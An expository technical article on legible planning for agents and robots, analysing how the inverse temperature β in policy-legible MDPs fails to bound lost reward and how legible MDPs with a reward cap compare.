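# Trading expected reward for legibility: how a tunable parameter controls an agent's deviation from the optimal policy

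## What is legible behaviour, and how is its cost in reward measured?

Behaviour is legible when an observer can tell, early and with some confidence, what an agent (a robot, a program or a person) is trying to do. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together. The most efficient reach is a straight line, but for most of its length that line points at both bottles, so a person at the same table cannot tell which one the arm will grasp. If the arm swings out to the far side of its target, the person knows sooner, but the arm travels further. Legible planning is the study of how an agent should act when it earns reward for a task and somebody also needs to understand what the task is while it is under way.

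Designers use a number to control the trade-off between reward and legibility. In some methods it is an inverse temperature β, which describes how reliably the observer expects the agent to pick its best action. Other methods set a limit δ on the reward the agent may lose, or add a legibility score, weighted by α, to the reward. Understanding what these numbers do requires exact definitions of how legible a behaviour is and how much reward it gives up.

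### Choosing step by step

The standard model of an agent that acts over many steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft, describe it as a repeated exchange between an agent and its environment. The agent starts in a state s, such as a square in a maze. It takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and arrives in a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

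A discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third as much as an immediate one. In the textbook's navigation example, the agent receives 1 on reaching its goal and nothing before that, so a goal d steps away is worth γ^d. With the same γ, a five-step path is worth 0.59 and a seven-step path 0.48. The two-step detour therefore lowers the agent's discounted reward by 0.11, even though the agent reaches the same goal.

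A policy π specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The value V^π(s) is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that starts in state s and follows π. An optimal policy has the highest value any policy can reach, written V*(s). Agarwal and colleagues show that at least one policy is optimal from every starting state at once, and that it needs neither randomness nor memory of the past. There may be more than one such policy.

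The last piece is the Q-value. Q*(s,a) is the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

The best action in a state has a Q-value equal to V*(s), and every other action has a lower one. The difference, V*(s) − Q*(s,a), is the expected reward the agent gives up by taking action a once. It includes the later consequences of the action as well as the immediate reward, so it is large for an action that loses no immediate reward but closes off a short path.

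Legibility matters only when the agent could have had a different goal. *Guess what I'm doing* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2022) defines a policy-legible MDP, which replaces the task reward with a legibility score containing β. The paper represents each possible goal by its own reward function in one shared world, so every action has a separate Q-value, Q_g(s,a), for each goal g. The agent pursues only one of these goals. The other Q-values give the value of the same action to an agent with a different goal, and an observer who does not know the agent's goal needs the Q-values for all the goals.

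### How an observer infers a goal

The usual model of that observer comes from cognitive psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people work out goals by running a model of planning backwards, an idea already present in the same authors' *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). The forward half of the model gives the probability that an agent with goal g takes action a:

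P(a|s,g) = exp(βQ_g(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ_g(s,a′)), summed over the available actions a′.

This is a softmax rule, so worse actions are exponentially less likely but still possible. At β = 0 the modelled agent picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action almost every time. The model includes this noise because an observer who expected perfect choices would assign probability zero to any wasted step, and one wasted step could then rule out every goal on the list.

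The backward half is Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior probability P(g) for each goal and multiplies it by the probability of the observed action under that goal. Dividing by the total over all goals turns the products into probabilities again:

P(g|s,a) = P(a|s,g) P(g) / Σ P(a|s,g′) P(g′), summed over the possible goals g′.

After the next action the observer repeats the calculation with the new probabilities as the prior, so evidence accumulates along the path.

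Baker and colleagues compared this model with the judgements of 16 participants, who watched a dot move through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high towards one of three lettered goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In two of the conditions, the shortest paths to goals A and B followed the same route around a wall. Participants gave A and B similar probabilities until the dot had passed the wall, when a step towards one of them was enough to tell which goal it was heading for. When the researchers cut a gap in the wall that opened a direct route to B, the same walk around the wall lowered participants' probability for B well before the paths parted, because the dot had passed up the direct route.

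The version of the model that best fitted these ratings had β = 2.0 and allowed the goal to change after any action with probability 0.25. An observer who expects such changes gives recent moves more weight than old ones, so a legible agent's clear first move may count for less as it continues to act. The experiment used very simple mazes and 16 people from one university's subject pool, so it is better evidence for the general form of the inference than for any particular value of β.

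Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, brought this kind of inference to robots. In the fuller account by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, the observer watches part of a movement and compares the possible goals by how efficient the movement would be for each. Write C for the cost of the path so far and D_g(x) for the cost of the cheapest path from point x to goal g. If the robot started at S and is now at Q, the probability of goal g is proportional to

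exp(−[C + D_g(Q) − D_g(S)]) × P(g).

The bracket measures how large a detour the observed path would be for a robot heading to g. Each goal's prior weight shrinks exponentially with this detour, so a goal with no detour keeps its full weight. Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal over time. They give more weight to the early part of the movement, because an observer gains little if the goal becomes clear only when the hand closes on the bottle.

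### Three routes to one goal

In a small example, an agent is heading for goal A, but an observer thinks goal B is equally likely. The agent can take a direct, a middle or a wide route. It loses one unit of reward per unit of distance, with no discounting, and each route counts as a single action. For an agent heading for A, the routes have Q-values of −5, −6 and −8. For an agent heading for B, the direct route also has a Q-value of −5, but the other two have Q-values of −8 and −12 because they lead away from B and the agent would have to come back.

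With β = 1, the values of exp(−5), exp(−6) and exp(−8) for goal A are 0.00674, 0.00248 and 0.00034, which add up to 0.00955. Dividing each by that sum gives the probability that an agent heading for A would choose each route. The same calculation for goal B uses exp(−5), exp(−8) and exp(−12), which add up to 0.00708. With equal priors, Bayes' rule divides a route's probability under A by the sum of its probabilities under A and B. For the middle route, the probability that the agent is heading for A is 0.259 / (0.259 + 0.047) = 0.85.

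| Route | Q-value for A | Q-value for B | Probability of route if bound for A | Probability of route if bound for B | Observer's probability for A | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −5 | −5 | 0.705 | 0.952 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Middle | −6 | −8 | 0.259 | 0.047 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Wide | −8 | −12 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 3 |

The reward lost is the best Q-value for A, −5, minus the chosen route's Q-value for A. This loss depends only on the Q-values for A, the true goal, whereas the observer's probability depends on the Q-values for both goals.

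The direct route suits both goals equally well, but it leaves the observer's probability for A at 0.43 rather than 0.50. An agent bound for A sometimes takes the middle route, which is a tolerable second option, while an agent bound for B has no tolerable alternative and goes direct 95% of the time, so the direct route is weak evidence for B. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula compares the observed path with the optimal path to each goal instead of with all the available actions, and it gives 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98 for the same three routes. Both versions rank the routes in the same order and give nearly the same values in the clear cases.

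Giving up the first unit of reward raises the observer's probability of A by 0.42, while giving up the next two raises it by only 0.13 in total. Part of this difference arises because the probability scale flattens near 1. On the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by that of B, the evidence from a route is β times the difference between its two Q-values, minus a constant that is the same for all routes (0.30 here). The differences are 0, 2 and 4, so each wider route adds the same amount of evidence. But the agent gives up 1 unit of reward for the first increase and 2 for the second, so even on this scale, further clarity requires giving up more reward.

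β has no effect on the price of a given route. If the observer reasons with β = 2, the middle route leads to a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.85, and it still costs 1. What β changes is how much an observer of that kind learns from it.

Legibility differs from two properties with similar names, predictability and explicability. Dragan and Srinivasa define predictability as how well the behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, whereas legibility concerns inferring the goal from the behaviour. In the table's example, an observer who knows that the agent is going to A gives the direct route a probability of 0.705 and the wide route 0.035, so the most predictable route is also the least legible. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define the terms slightly differently. They call a plan explicable if it is close to what an observer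 who knows the goal expects, which is nearly Dragan and Srinivasa's predictability, and predictable if its opening leaves few possible continuations. They define legibility as the reduction of ambiguity over goals, and say that earlier authors had used that term consistently. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, also treat the three as separate modes of interpretable behaviour.

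An agent that cared only about legibility would have no reason to stop at the wide route. A fourth route worth −20 to an agent bound for A and −30 to one bound for B would raise the observer's probability for A above 0.99, at a cost of 15 in reward. Dragan and Srinivasa prove a general version of this for a robot with two possible goals and a cost based on squared velocity: bending the path further from the rival goal always raises the legibility score, however high the path's cost. They regard this as a failure of the observer model, since real people who see a wild detour may decide that the robot is broken or doing something else. A legibility score therefore needs a measure of cost beside it, and that measure has to work for more than one choice.

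### What a long series of concessions costs

In the three-route example, the agent chooses only once, and the table shows the reward loss directly. But an agent in an MDP may depart from the optimal policy at many steps, in states it would never have visited otherwise. Its reward loss is V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀), the value of the optimal policy at the starting state minus the value of the policy π that the agent follows. This loss equals the sum of the single-step shortfalls.

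The derivation needs one trick, which is to imagine an agent that takes its first action from π and then behaves optimally. Its value is Q*(s₀,a₀), averaged over the first actions that π might take. The reward loss splits at that point into two parts:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[V*(s₀) − Q*(s₀,a₀)] + E[Q*(s₀,a₀) − V^π(s₀)].

The first part is the shortfall of the first action. In the second part, the imagined agent and the real one have both taken the same first action, so they have received the same reward and face the same probabilities for the next state s₁. Those terms cancel. All that remains is the difference in how they continue, discounted by one step:

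E[Q*(s₀,a₀) − V^π(s₀)] = γ E[V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁)].

The right-hand side is the original question again, asked from s₁ instead of s₀. Splitting it in the same way produces the shortfall of the second action and a remainder multiplied by γ², and so on. When rewards are bounded the remainder shrinks to nothing, because γ is less than 1, and the result is

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^t (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t)) ],

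where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and the expectation is over the states and actions that come up when the agent follows π. This is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which relates the values of any two policies. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves the general version by the same repeated step and credits it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, a similar identity holds with a finite sum and no discounting.

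The identity is exact, so the sum counts every shortfall exactly once. For example, suppose an agent on an open grid receives a reward of −1 each turn until it reaches its goal, with no discounting. A step towards the goal has a shortfall of 0. Waiting for a turn has a shortfall of 1, and a step directly away has a shortfall of 2, one for the wasted step and one for the step back. The sum includes the full 2 when the agent steps away. The step back then adds 0, because it is optimal from the agent's new position.

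The sum has to follow the path the agent actually takes, because each shortfall compares an action only with the best one available in the current state, and earlier detours have already lowered what is available. An agent that limits each shortfall but not the total can make a concession of 0.1 that looks negligible, end up in a slightly worse position, and make another from there. After 40 such steps it has lost 4 units, more than it would have lost by choosing the wide route once. With discounting and no end to the task, a concession of c at every step adds up to c/(1−γ). For c = 0.1, the total is 1 if γ = 0.9 and 10 if γ = 0.99, so an agent that gives more weight to the distant future loses more through repeated small concessions.

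The reward loss given by the identity is an average over chance events, so it does not limit how much reward a single run can lose. When actions have uncertain outcomes, a legible agent may earn more on a lucky run than an optimal agent does on an unlucky one.

### When clarity costs nothing

No term in the sum can be negative, so the reward loss is zero exactly when every action the agent takes is optimal. When several actions tie for the best Q-value, the agent can choose the most legible one without losing any reward.

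Faria and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze that has two goals, A and B. The agent is heading for B. One optimal path passes through A, so someone who sees only the first few moves could easily conclude that A is the destination. Another optimal path, the legible one, moves away from A as early as possible while still getting closer to B. Both paths earn the same reward, so a planner that maximises reward alone may pick the confusing one simply because of the order in which it compares actions.

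To see the size of the effect, suppose the three-route example gains a fourth route, worth −5 to an agent bound for A and −9 to one bound for B. With β = 1 and equal priors, an agent that takes the new route brings the observer's probability for A to 0.96 without losing any reward. That is far better than the result of taking the middle route, which gives up one unit of reward. The direct route becomes more misleading. The observer's probability for A after seeing it falls from 0.43 to 0.31, because an agent bound for A now has an equally good alternative and would take it as often as the direct one.

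How often such ties occur depends on the environment. Open grids have many of them. A goal four squares east and three squares north has 35 shortest paths, and an agent can choose among them according to where the rival goals lie. Ties can also serve predictability in Chakraborti and colleagues' sense. In one of their grid examples, all the plans shown are optimal from the observer's point of view, but only one has a first move that leaves a single possible continuation. A robot hand moving through free space has no such ties under the squared-velocity cost that Dragan and Srinivasa use in their examples. The optimal path is the straight line to the target, and any bend increases the cost, although a slight bend increases it very little.

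Sometimes the most efficient path is also the most legible. Dragan and Srinivasa give the example of a robot reaching for the middle one of several goals placed side by side. A swing to either side would suggest one of the outer goals, so the most legible movement is the predictable one, and the robot loses no efficiency. The observer may still be unsure of the goal for much of the reach, but no detour would help.

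## What does the constant β control in a policy-legible MDP?

An agent rewarded only for legibility has no reason to limit its detours, so its designer needs a way to keep it near the optimal policy. The policy-legible MDP (PoLMDP) of Faria, Melo and Paiva has one adjustable constant that looks suited to this, the inverse temperature β. Faria's doctoral thesis, *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions* (2023), describes β as a non-negative constant that sets how closely the legible reward tracks the best expected reward for the task. However, depending on the task, a larger β can bring the agent's behaviour closer to the optimum, take it further away or make no difference, and the designer cannot predict which from β alone.

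### How a legible reward replaces the task reward

A PoLMDP is the tuple ⟨S, A, P, r_leg, γ, β⟩. The states S, actions A, transition probabilities P and discount factor γ are those of the ordinary task. There are N possible goals, each with its own reward function, and the agent pursues goal n. Instead of the reward for goal n, it receives the legible reward

r_leg(s,a) = exp(βQ_n(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ_m(s,a)), summed over all N goals m, including n.

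The score lies between 0 and 1. Faria and colleagues interpret it as the probability that an observer would assign to goal n after seeing action a in state s, if the observer initially thought all the goals equally likely.

To compute a legible policy, the designer first solves N ordinary MDPs, one for each goal. The formula then turns their Q-values into a score, r_leg, for every state and action. Finally, the designer solves one more MDP with the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor, but with r_leg as the reward. Its optimal policy is the legible policy. A world with six goals therefore requires solving seven MDPs. Standard methods can solve all of them because the score depends only on the current state and action. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, count this simplicity among the method's advantages. They add that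 the method needs the optimal policy for the current objective during training, which is hard to supply when several agents are learning at once and changing their policies.

With two goals, A and B, and an agent bound for A, the score depends only on the gap Q_A − Q_B:

r_leg = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B))).

In the earlier example, the direct, middle and wide routes have gaps of 0, 2 and 4, so with β = 1 they score 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. An agent heading for A gives up 0, 1 and 3 units of reward by taking them. The score includes the task reward only through the Q-values, and the last MDP has no term for the reward that the agent gives up. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025), a later paper that applies the method to teams, likewise describes an agent that maximises the legible reward alone. β could therefore keep the agent near the optimal policy only through the shape of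 the score.

### Why a large β might limit the detour

A larger β arguably lets the agent stay closer to the optimal policy. An observer with a large β expects the agent to choose well and so infers a lot from a small advantage, which means the agent needs less exaggeration to make its goal clear. Suppose a designer is satisfied once the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.95. With two goals, this requires a gap of 2.94/β. At β = 1 the middle route falls short, so the agent must take the wide route and lose 3 units of reward. At β = 2 the middle route is enough, and the agent loses only 1.

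The argument works for an agent that stops once it is clear enough, but a PoLMDP agent takes the route with the highest score. If we add the fourth route from the earlier example, worth −20 to an agent bound for A and −30 to one bound for B, its gap is 10. At β = 0.1 it scores 0.73, against 0.60 for the wide route and 0.55 for the middle one. At β = 2 it scores within a few billionths of 1, and the wide route scores 0.9997. The larger β makes the fourth route's advantage tiny, but the agent takes that route in both cases and loses 15 units of reward, because it maximises the score however small the advantage.

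This holds whenever there are two goals and a single decision. The score rises with the gap for every positive β, so β cannot change the agent's ranking of its actions.

A very large β can change the agent's choice through rounding error. In double-precision arithmetic, the score rounds to exactly 1 once β times the gap exceeds about 37. At β = 20 the middle, wide and fourth routes all score 1, so the agent's choice among them depends on the order in which the program compares them.

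### What happens at the two extremes

At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the score is 1/N for every action in every state. All policies then earn the same legible reward, including the worst ones, so setting β to 0 does not give back the optimal policy. One end of the range should do that if β described how closely the agent follows the optimal policy.

For a small positive β, exp(βQ) is close to 1 + βQ, and the score is approximately

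r_leg ≈ 1/N + (β/N)(Q_n − Q̄),

where Q̄ is the average of the Q-values for all N goals. The agent ranks actions by how much better they are for its own goal than for the average goal. An action that is slightly bad for goal n but terrible for the others can easily come out on top. β only multiplies the difference, so within the range where the approximation holds, changing β tenfold normally leaves the policy as it was.

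As β grows without bound, the score tends to 1 wherever goal n has the highest Q-value and to 0 wherever another goal has a higher one, regardless of the size of the difference. If k goals tie for the highest, n among them, it tends to 1/k. Among the four routes, the middle, wide and fourth all score 1 in the limit, although they reduce the agent's reward by 1, 3 and 15 units. The direct route, which is optimal, is equally good for both goals and scores ½, so the limit rules it out.

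### A larger β can take the agent further from the optimum

When the agent makes more than one decision, β can change what it does. Suppose goal A is a room with two doors, the agent can reach it by two routes of two steps each, and later rewards are not discounted.

Route Y costs 5. Reaching a fork that is 3 away from both A and B costs 2, and entering A from there costs 3. The first step serves both goals equally well, so its gap is 0. The door into A is 3 away from B, so an agent heading for B would waste 3 by going in, and the gap at the second step is 3.

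Route X has a cost of 7, with 3 for entering a corridor that leads only to A's other door and 4 for walking down it. Continuing from that door to B adds a cost of 1. An agent going to B could also take this route, at a total cost of 8, so the gap is 1 at both the first and second steps.

The agent adds up the scores of the two steps and takes the route with the higher total:

| β | Total score of Y | Total score of X | Choice | Reward lost (Y costs 5, X costs 7) | Reward lost (Y costs 7, X costs 5) |
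|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.05 | Y | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.24 | Y | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.46 | X | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.76 | X | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 2.00 | X | 2 | 0 |

With the costs as described, the agent takes the optimal route when β is small, but raising β above about 0.96 makes it take a route that costs 2 more.

The switch happens because no single step can score more than 1. When β is small, the scores grow almost in proportion to the gaps, and Y has the larger total gap, 3 against 2. When β is large, Y's second step scores close to 1, which cannot make up for the 0.5 it scores on the first. X has a small lead at both steps, which is now enough for a high score at each. In this example, β decides whether the agent prefers one strong signal or a weaker signal throughout. The agent has good reason to prefer steady clarity if its observer picks up small cues,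 but this preference does not depend on the routes' rewards.

The last column of the table confirms this. If the first leg of Y costs 4 instead of 2, and the first leg of X costs 1 instead of 3, the totals become 7 for Y and 5 for X. The gaps don't change, because the first leg costs the same whichever goal the agent is heading for, so the scores and choices don't change either. A large β now gives the optimal route, and a small β gives one that costs 2 more.

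More generally, any penalty that is the same for every goal cancels out of the score. Suppose a warehouse robot can make its destination clearer by crossing a wet floor where it might fall. A fall is equally bad whichever item the robot is fetching, so the risk lowers all the Q-values for that step by the same amount, and r_leg stays the same at any β.

The example also contradicts Faria's conclusion in the thesis that the actions PoLMDP generates are "a subset of optimal actions" for the underlying task. That conclusion is true of the maze the thesis uses to introduce the method, where the legible and confusing paths are equally short, but false of route X when X costs 7. The 2025 paper's illustration also seems to conflict with it, because Faria and colleagues show an agent that keeps as far as possible from the other apples on its way to a golden apple, instead of taking the most direct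 path. The conclusion would hold if the designer restricted the agent to actions that tie for the best Q-value, but PoLMDP does not include that restriction.

### Three or more goals

With at least three goals, β can reorder the agent's options even in a single decision. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(βQ_n) gives

r_leg = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β(Q_n − Q_m))), summed over the rival goals m.

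When β is small, the sum depends mainly on the average gap. As β grows, the rival with the smallest gap makes up a growing share of the sum, until it accounts for nearly all of it.

A robot might reach for bottle A when bottle B is close beside it and bottle C is at the far end of the table. One movement swings away from C and gives A a gap of 9 over C but only 1 over B. A more even movement gives A a gap of 3 over each. At β = 0.1, the swing scores 0.43 and the even movement 0.40, so the robot chooses the swing, which mainly separates A from C, although nobody was likely to confuse those two. Above a β of about 0.3, the robot chooses the even movement. At β = 1, for example, the even movement scores 0.91 and the swing 0.73.

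The even movement is probably more useful for most observers, since people are more likely to confuse neighbouring goals than distant ones. This is a reason to avoid a very small β when there are many goals. But the gaps don't determine how much expected reward a robot bound for A gives up, which could be small or large for either movement.

### Why being near the goal counts as evidence

The score also differs from the exact Bayesian inference it resembles. For each goal, an exact observer divides exp(βQ) by its sum over all available actions before comparing goals. PoLMDP skips this division and compares the Q-values for different goals directly. *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) uses an update with this division in its legible MDP, where the observer's belief is part of the state.

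A Q-value includes the distance still to go. An agent close to A has a high Q-value for A whatever it does next, so its position counts as evidence for A in the score, even if its action moves it away from A. For example, an agent might be in a corridor, one step from A and ten steps from B in the opposite direction. Each turn has a reward of −1, without discounting, and β = 1.

| Move | Q-value for A | Q-value for B | r_leg for an agent bound for A | Exact probability of A |
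|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards A | −1 | −12 | 0.99998 | 0.88 |
| Wait | −2 | −11 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |
| Step towards B | −3 | −10 | 0.9991 | 0.12 |

An exact observer who sees the agent step away from A and towards B thinks that A is unlikely, but PoLMDP gives the same step a score of 0.999 for A.

An agent's position is sometimes fair evidence of its goal, because an agent near A may have just walked there. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot record that walk. Suppose the agent started equally far from both goals, moves have certain outcomes and there is no discounting. With β = 1, the PoLMDP score then equals the probability that Dragan and Srinivasa's formula gives at the point the agent has just reached. That formula compares the path so far with the optimal path from the starting point, so it subtracts any head start towards one goal. PoLMDP does not,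 so an agent that starts beside A gets the same score there as one that walked to that spot. Faria defends the simpler score by arguing that each decision in an MDP is independent of the states and actions before it. This describes well how the agent chooses, but an observer who is unsure of the goal can still learn from the earlier moves.

The omission also makes the score sensitive to how much each goal is worth. If a designer adds 5 to every Q-value for A, an exact observer's conclusions do not change, because agents heading for A still rank their actions the same way. But in the PoLMDP score, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of exp(5β), which is about 148 at β = 1.

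With only two goals, the missing division shifts the log-odds of all actions in a given state by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Over many steps, however, it gives the agent a reason to go to states where every action scores well, and once there the agent has little reason to prefer one action over another. Suppose the corridor agent loses 1 unit of task reward per turn until it reaches A, with γ = 0.9 for both the task reward and the legible reward. At β = 1, it collects a total legible reward of 9.99 if it walks into A and stays there, and 9.93 if it stands next to A forever. Compared with entering A, standing outside loses 9 units of task reward but only 0.06 units of legible reward. At β = 2, the difference in legible reward is less than 0.001.

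The agent still goes in if it keeps earning legible reward at the goal, though the margin is narrow. If the designer ends the episode on arrival, going in earns about 1 in total and waiting outside earns 9.93, so the agent never arrives. Liu and colleagues say that the completeness of PoLMDP is hard to guarantee. A planning method is complete if it finds a way to the goal whenever one exists, and an agent that prefers to wait at the door would fail this test. The problem did not appear in Faria's maze experiments, where PoLMDP found a solution within the time limit in every test comparing it with the legible MDP. A designer can avoid the problem by treating the goal as a state in which the agent remains, but raising β will not solve it.

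### When an inverse temperature does limit the loss

There is an agent for which β does control the distance from the optimum. It draws its own actions at random from the softmax rule that the observer model assumes, so that π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Z. Here Q* is the Q-value for its true goal, and Z is the sum of exp(βQ*(s,a′)) over the available actions a′. Its expected reward loss is never more than

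ln|A| / (β(1−γ)),

where |A| is the number of actions. The proof takes three steps. Write H for the entropy of the policy in state s, which is the average of −ln π(a|s).

1. The rule gives ln π(a|s) = βQ*(s,a) − ln Z. Averaging both sides over the agent's actions gives E[Q*(s,a)] = (ln Z − H)/β.
2. One of the terms in Z is exp(βV*(s)), so ln Z is at least βV*(s). The entropy of a choice among |A| actions is at most ln|A|. The expected shortfall V*(s) − E[Q*(s,a)] is therefore at most ln|A|/β in every state.
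3. The total reward loss is the discounted sum of these shortfalls, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which gives the bound.

With five actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is 16.1 at β = 1, 1.6 at β = 10 and 0.16 at β = 100. At γ = 0.99, each figure is ten times larger. The bound can be too loose to be useful. If the agent's only reward is a single 1 for reaching its goal, it cannot lose more than 1, so at γ = 0.9 the bound is uninformative unless β exceeds 16. Actual losses are often much smaller than the bound. In the original choice among three routes, the bound for one decision is 1.10 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 2, while the expected losses are 0.36 and 0.13.

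This agent deviates from the optimal policy at random, which helps an observer little. An exact observer who knows that β = 1 gives A a probability of 0.55 on average over the agent's random choices among the three routes. The same observer would give A a probability of 0.85 if the agent took the middle route. At β = 2, the random agent loses less reward and the average falls to 0.53.

The softmax rule has the same form in both settings, but β describes how the agent behaves in the random case and what an observer expects of the agent in legible planning. Miura and Zilberstein write that their β represents "how rational the agent is assumed to be". The legible agent itself picks the highest-scoring action without any randomness. The guarantee for the random agent therefore doesn't carry over to PoLMDP, because an observer's assumption about the agent doesn't limit how much reward the agent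 gives up.

### Which values of β have been tried?

The published experiments give little evidence of how behaviour changes with β. Neither the 2022 preprint by Faria and colleagues nor the experimental chapters of Faria's thesis report the value used or test different values, although the thesis gives other settings, such as a discount factor of 0.9 for a task in which two agents collect food together. The 2025 paper defines the legible reward without mentioning β. In Faria's user study, people identified a robot's goal more often when it followed a legible policy, which is evidence for the method at some unreported β. Miura and Zilberstein report β = 1.0 for their own model, in an example where an agent spells a word with blocks.

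A reported value of β would mean little without the scale of the rewards, because β always multiplies a Q-value. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the score as doubling β. Suppose one goal is five steps away and another is seven. If each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the Q-values of a step that leads directly to both goals differ by 2, and at β = 2 the score for the nearer goal is 0.98. If the agent instead receives 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.9, the Q-values are 0.59 and 0.48, and the same β gives a score of 0.56. The food-collecting task in the thesis uses the second kind of reward, giving 1 for picking up an item and 0 otherwise, and has six items to choose between. At β = 1, the highest possible score in that task is 0.35, for an action with a Q-value of 1 for the right item and 0 for the other five.

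If β stands for an observer's expectations, it is natural to set it by asking observers. Baker and colleagues did this when they fitted β = 2.0 to people's judgements about a moving dot. A designer could show people short stretches of an agent's behaviour, record which goals they think likely, and use the task's own reward units to find the β that best reproduces their answers. This would make the legibility score more accurate, but the designer would still have to decide how much reward the agent may lose.

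Faria and colleagues suggest that future agents trade legibility for reward by switching between the legible policy and the optimal one as the situation requires, rather than through β. In one of their 2025 experiments, two hunters chase prey that flee from them, and the authors suspect that a leader who signals its intentions gives the prey time to gather.

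## How can an agent be given a fixed limit on lost reward?

A designer can cap the reward an agent gives up for legibility by writing the cap into the planning problem. Miura and Zilberstein did this when they introduced the legible MDP (L-MDP). Their method combines a measure of legibility, which tracks the observer's belief from step to step, with a limit δ on how much task reward the agent may give up with any action.

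### Putting the observer's belief into the state

An L-MDP starts from an ordinary MDP with several possible goals, one of which is the agent's. Its state is a pair ⟨s,b⟩, where s is the state of the world and b is the observer's belief, which assigns a probability to each goal. Initially, b is the observer's prior. Each step has three parts.

1. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′.
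2. The observer's belief changes by Bayes' rule. The new probability b′(g) is proportional to P_g(s′|s,a) × P(a|s,g) × b(g), where P(a|s,g) is the softmax rule with inverse temperature β.
3. The agent receives the reward −dist(b′, b*), where b* is the belief that gives the true goal a probability of 1.

The factor P_g(s′|s,a) cancels unless the world responds differently to agents with different goals. Miura and Zilberstein use the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. With two goals, this is √2 times the probability the observer still gives to the wrong goal. In the three-route example, the agent's reward is therefore −0.81 for the direct route, −0.22 for the middle one and −0.03 for the wide one.

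This reward stays below zero until the observer is certain. Miura and Zilberstein consider tasks that the agent ends by declaring its goal, which it can do only after reaching that goal, and they note that the observer becomes certain only when the agent makes this declaration. An L-MDP agent therefore has a reason to finish, unlike a PoLMDP agent, which earns a positive score for every turn it spends beside its goal. But that reason can be weak, because when the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.99, one more step reduces the agent's reward by only 0.014.

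Because b is part of the state, the agent can act differently in the same place depending on what the observer already thinks. Suppose there are three goals and the agent is bound for A. Agents bound for A or C take action x with probability 0.4, but agents bound for B take it with probability only 0.1. Action y is the reverse: agents bound for A or B take it with probability 0.4, and agents bound for C with probability 0.1. If the observer currently gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, action x raises the probability of A to 0.64 and action y raises it only to 0.43. If the observer suspects C instead of B, the two figures change places. The agent should argue against whichever rival the observer takes seriously, and a score like PoLMDP's, which depends only on the state and the action, cannot tell it which one that is. (With two goals and one action left to take, the belief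 makes no difference, because the action with the strongest evidence is best for any prior.)

Miura and Zilberstein illustrate the method with lettered blocks. The agent wants to spell ARMS, and the observer thinks it may want to spell RAMS. Every action reduces the reward by 1. Picking up a block always works, but putting one down fails with probability 0.1, and the block then falls on the table. The optimal policy starts by unstacking S, as would an agent spelling RAMS. In their example run of the most legible policy, the agent first stacks R on A. That makes RAMS harder or slower to spell, so an agent that wanted RAMS would be unlikely to do it. *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein, 2021) later reported initial evidence that people interpret this kind of legible behaviour better.

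### How much can the most legible policy lose?

Miura and Zilberstein remark that a maximally legible policy can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one in task reward. For example, an agent bound for A can take an open road, on which A and B are both 5 units away, or pay a toll of K to use another road, on which A is 5 units away and B is 7. With β = 1 and equal priors, taking the toll road raises the observer's probability for A to 0.85 if K is 1, and to 0.88 if K is 10 or 10,000. The size of the toll has little effect because, like the wet floor in the warehouse example, the toll falls on agents with either goal and so nearly cancels. The open road never raises the probability above 0.50. The most legible policy therefore takes the toll road however large K is, and loses K in reward.

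Optimizing only for legibility can be dangerous as well as wasteful. In another of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, a red car approaches an intersection where a blue car is waiting to turn across its path. The red car can accelerate to show that it will not yield, but if legibility is its only objective, it may not stop when the car ahead of it slows down.

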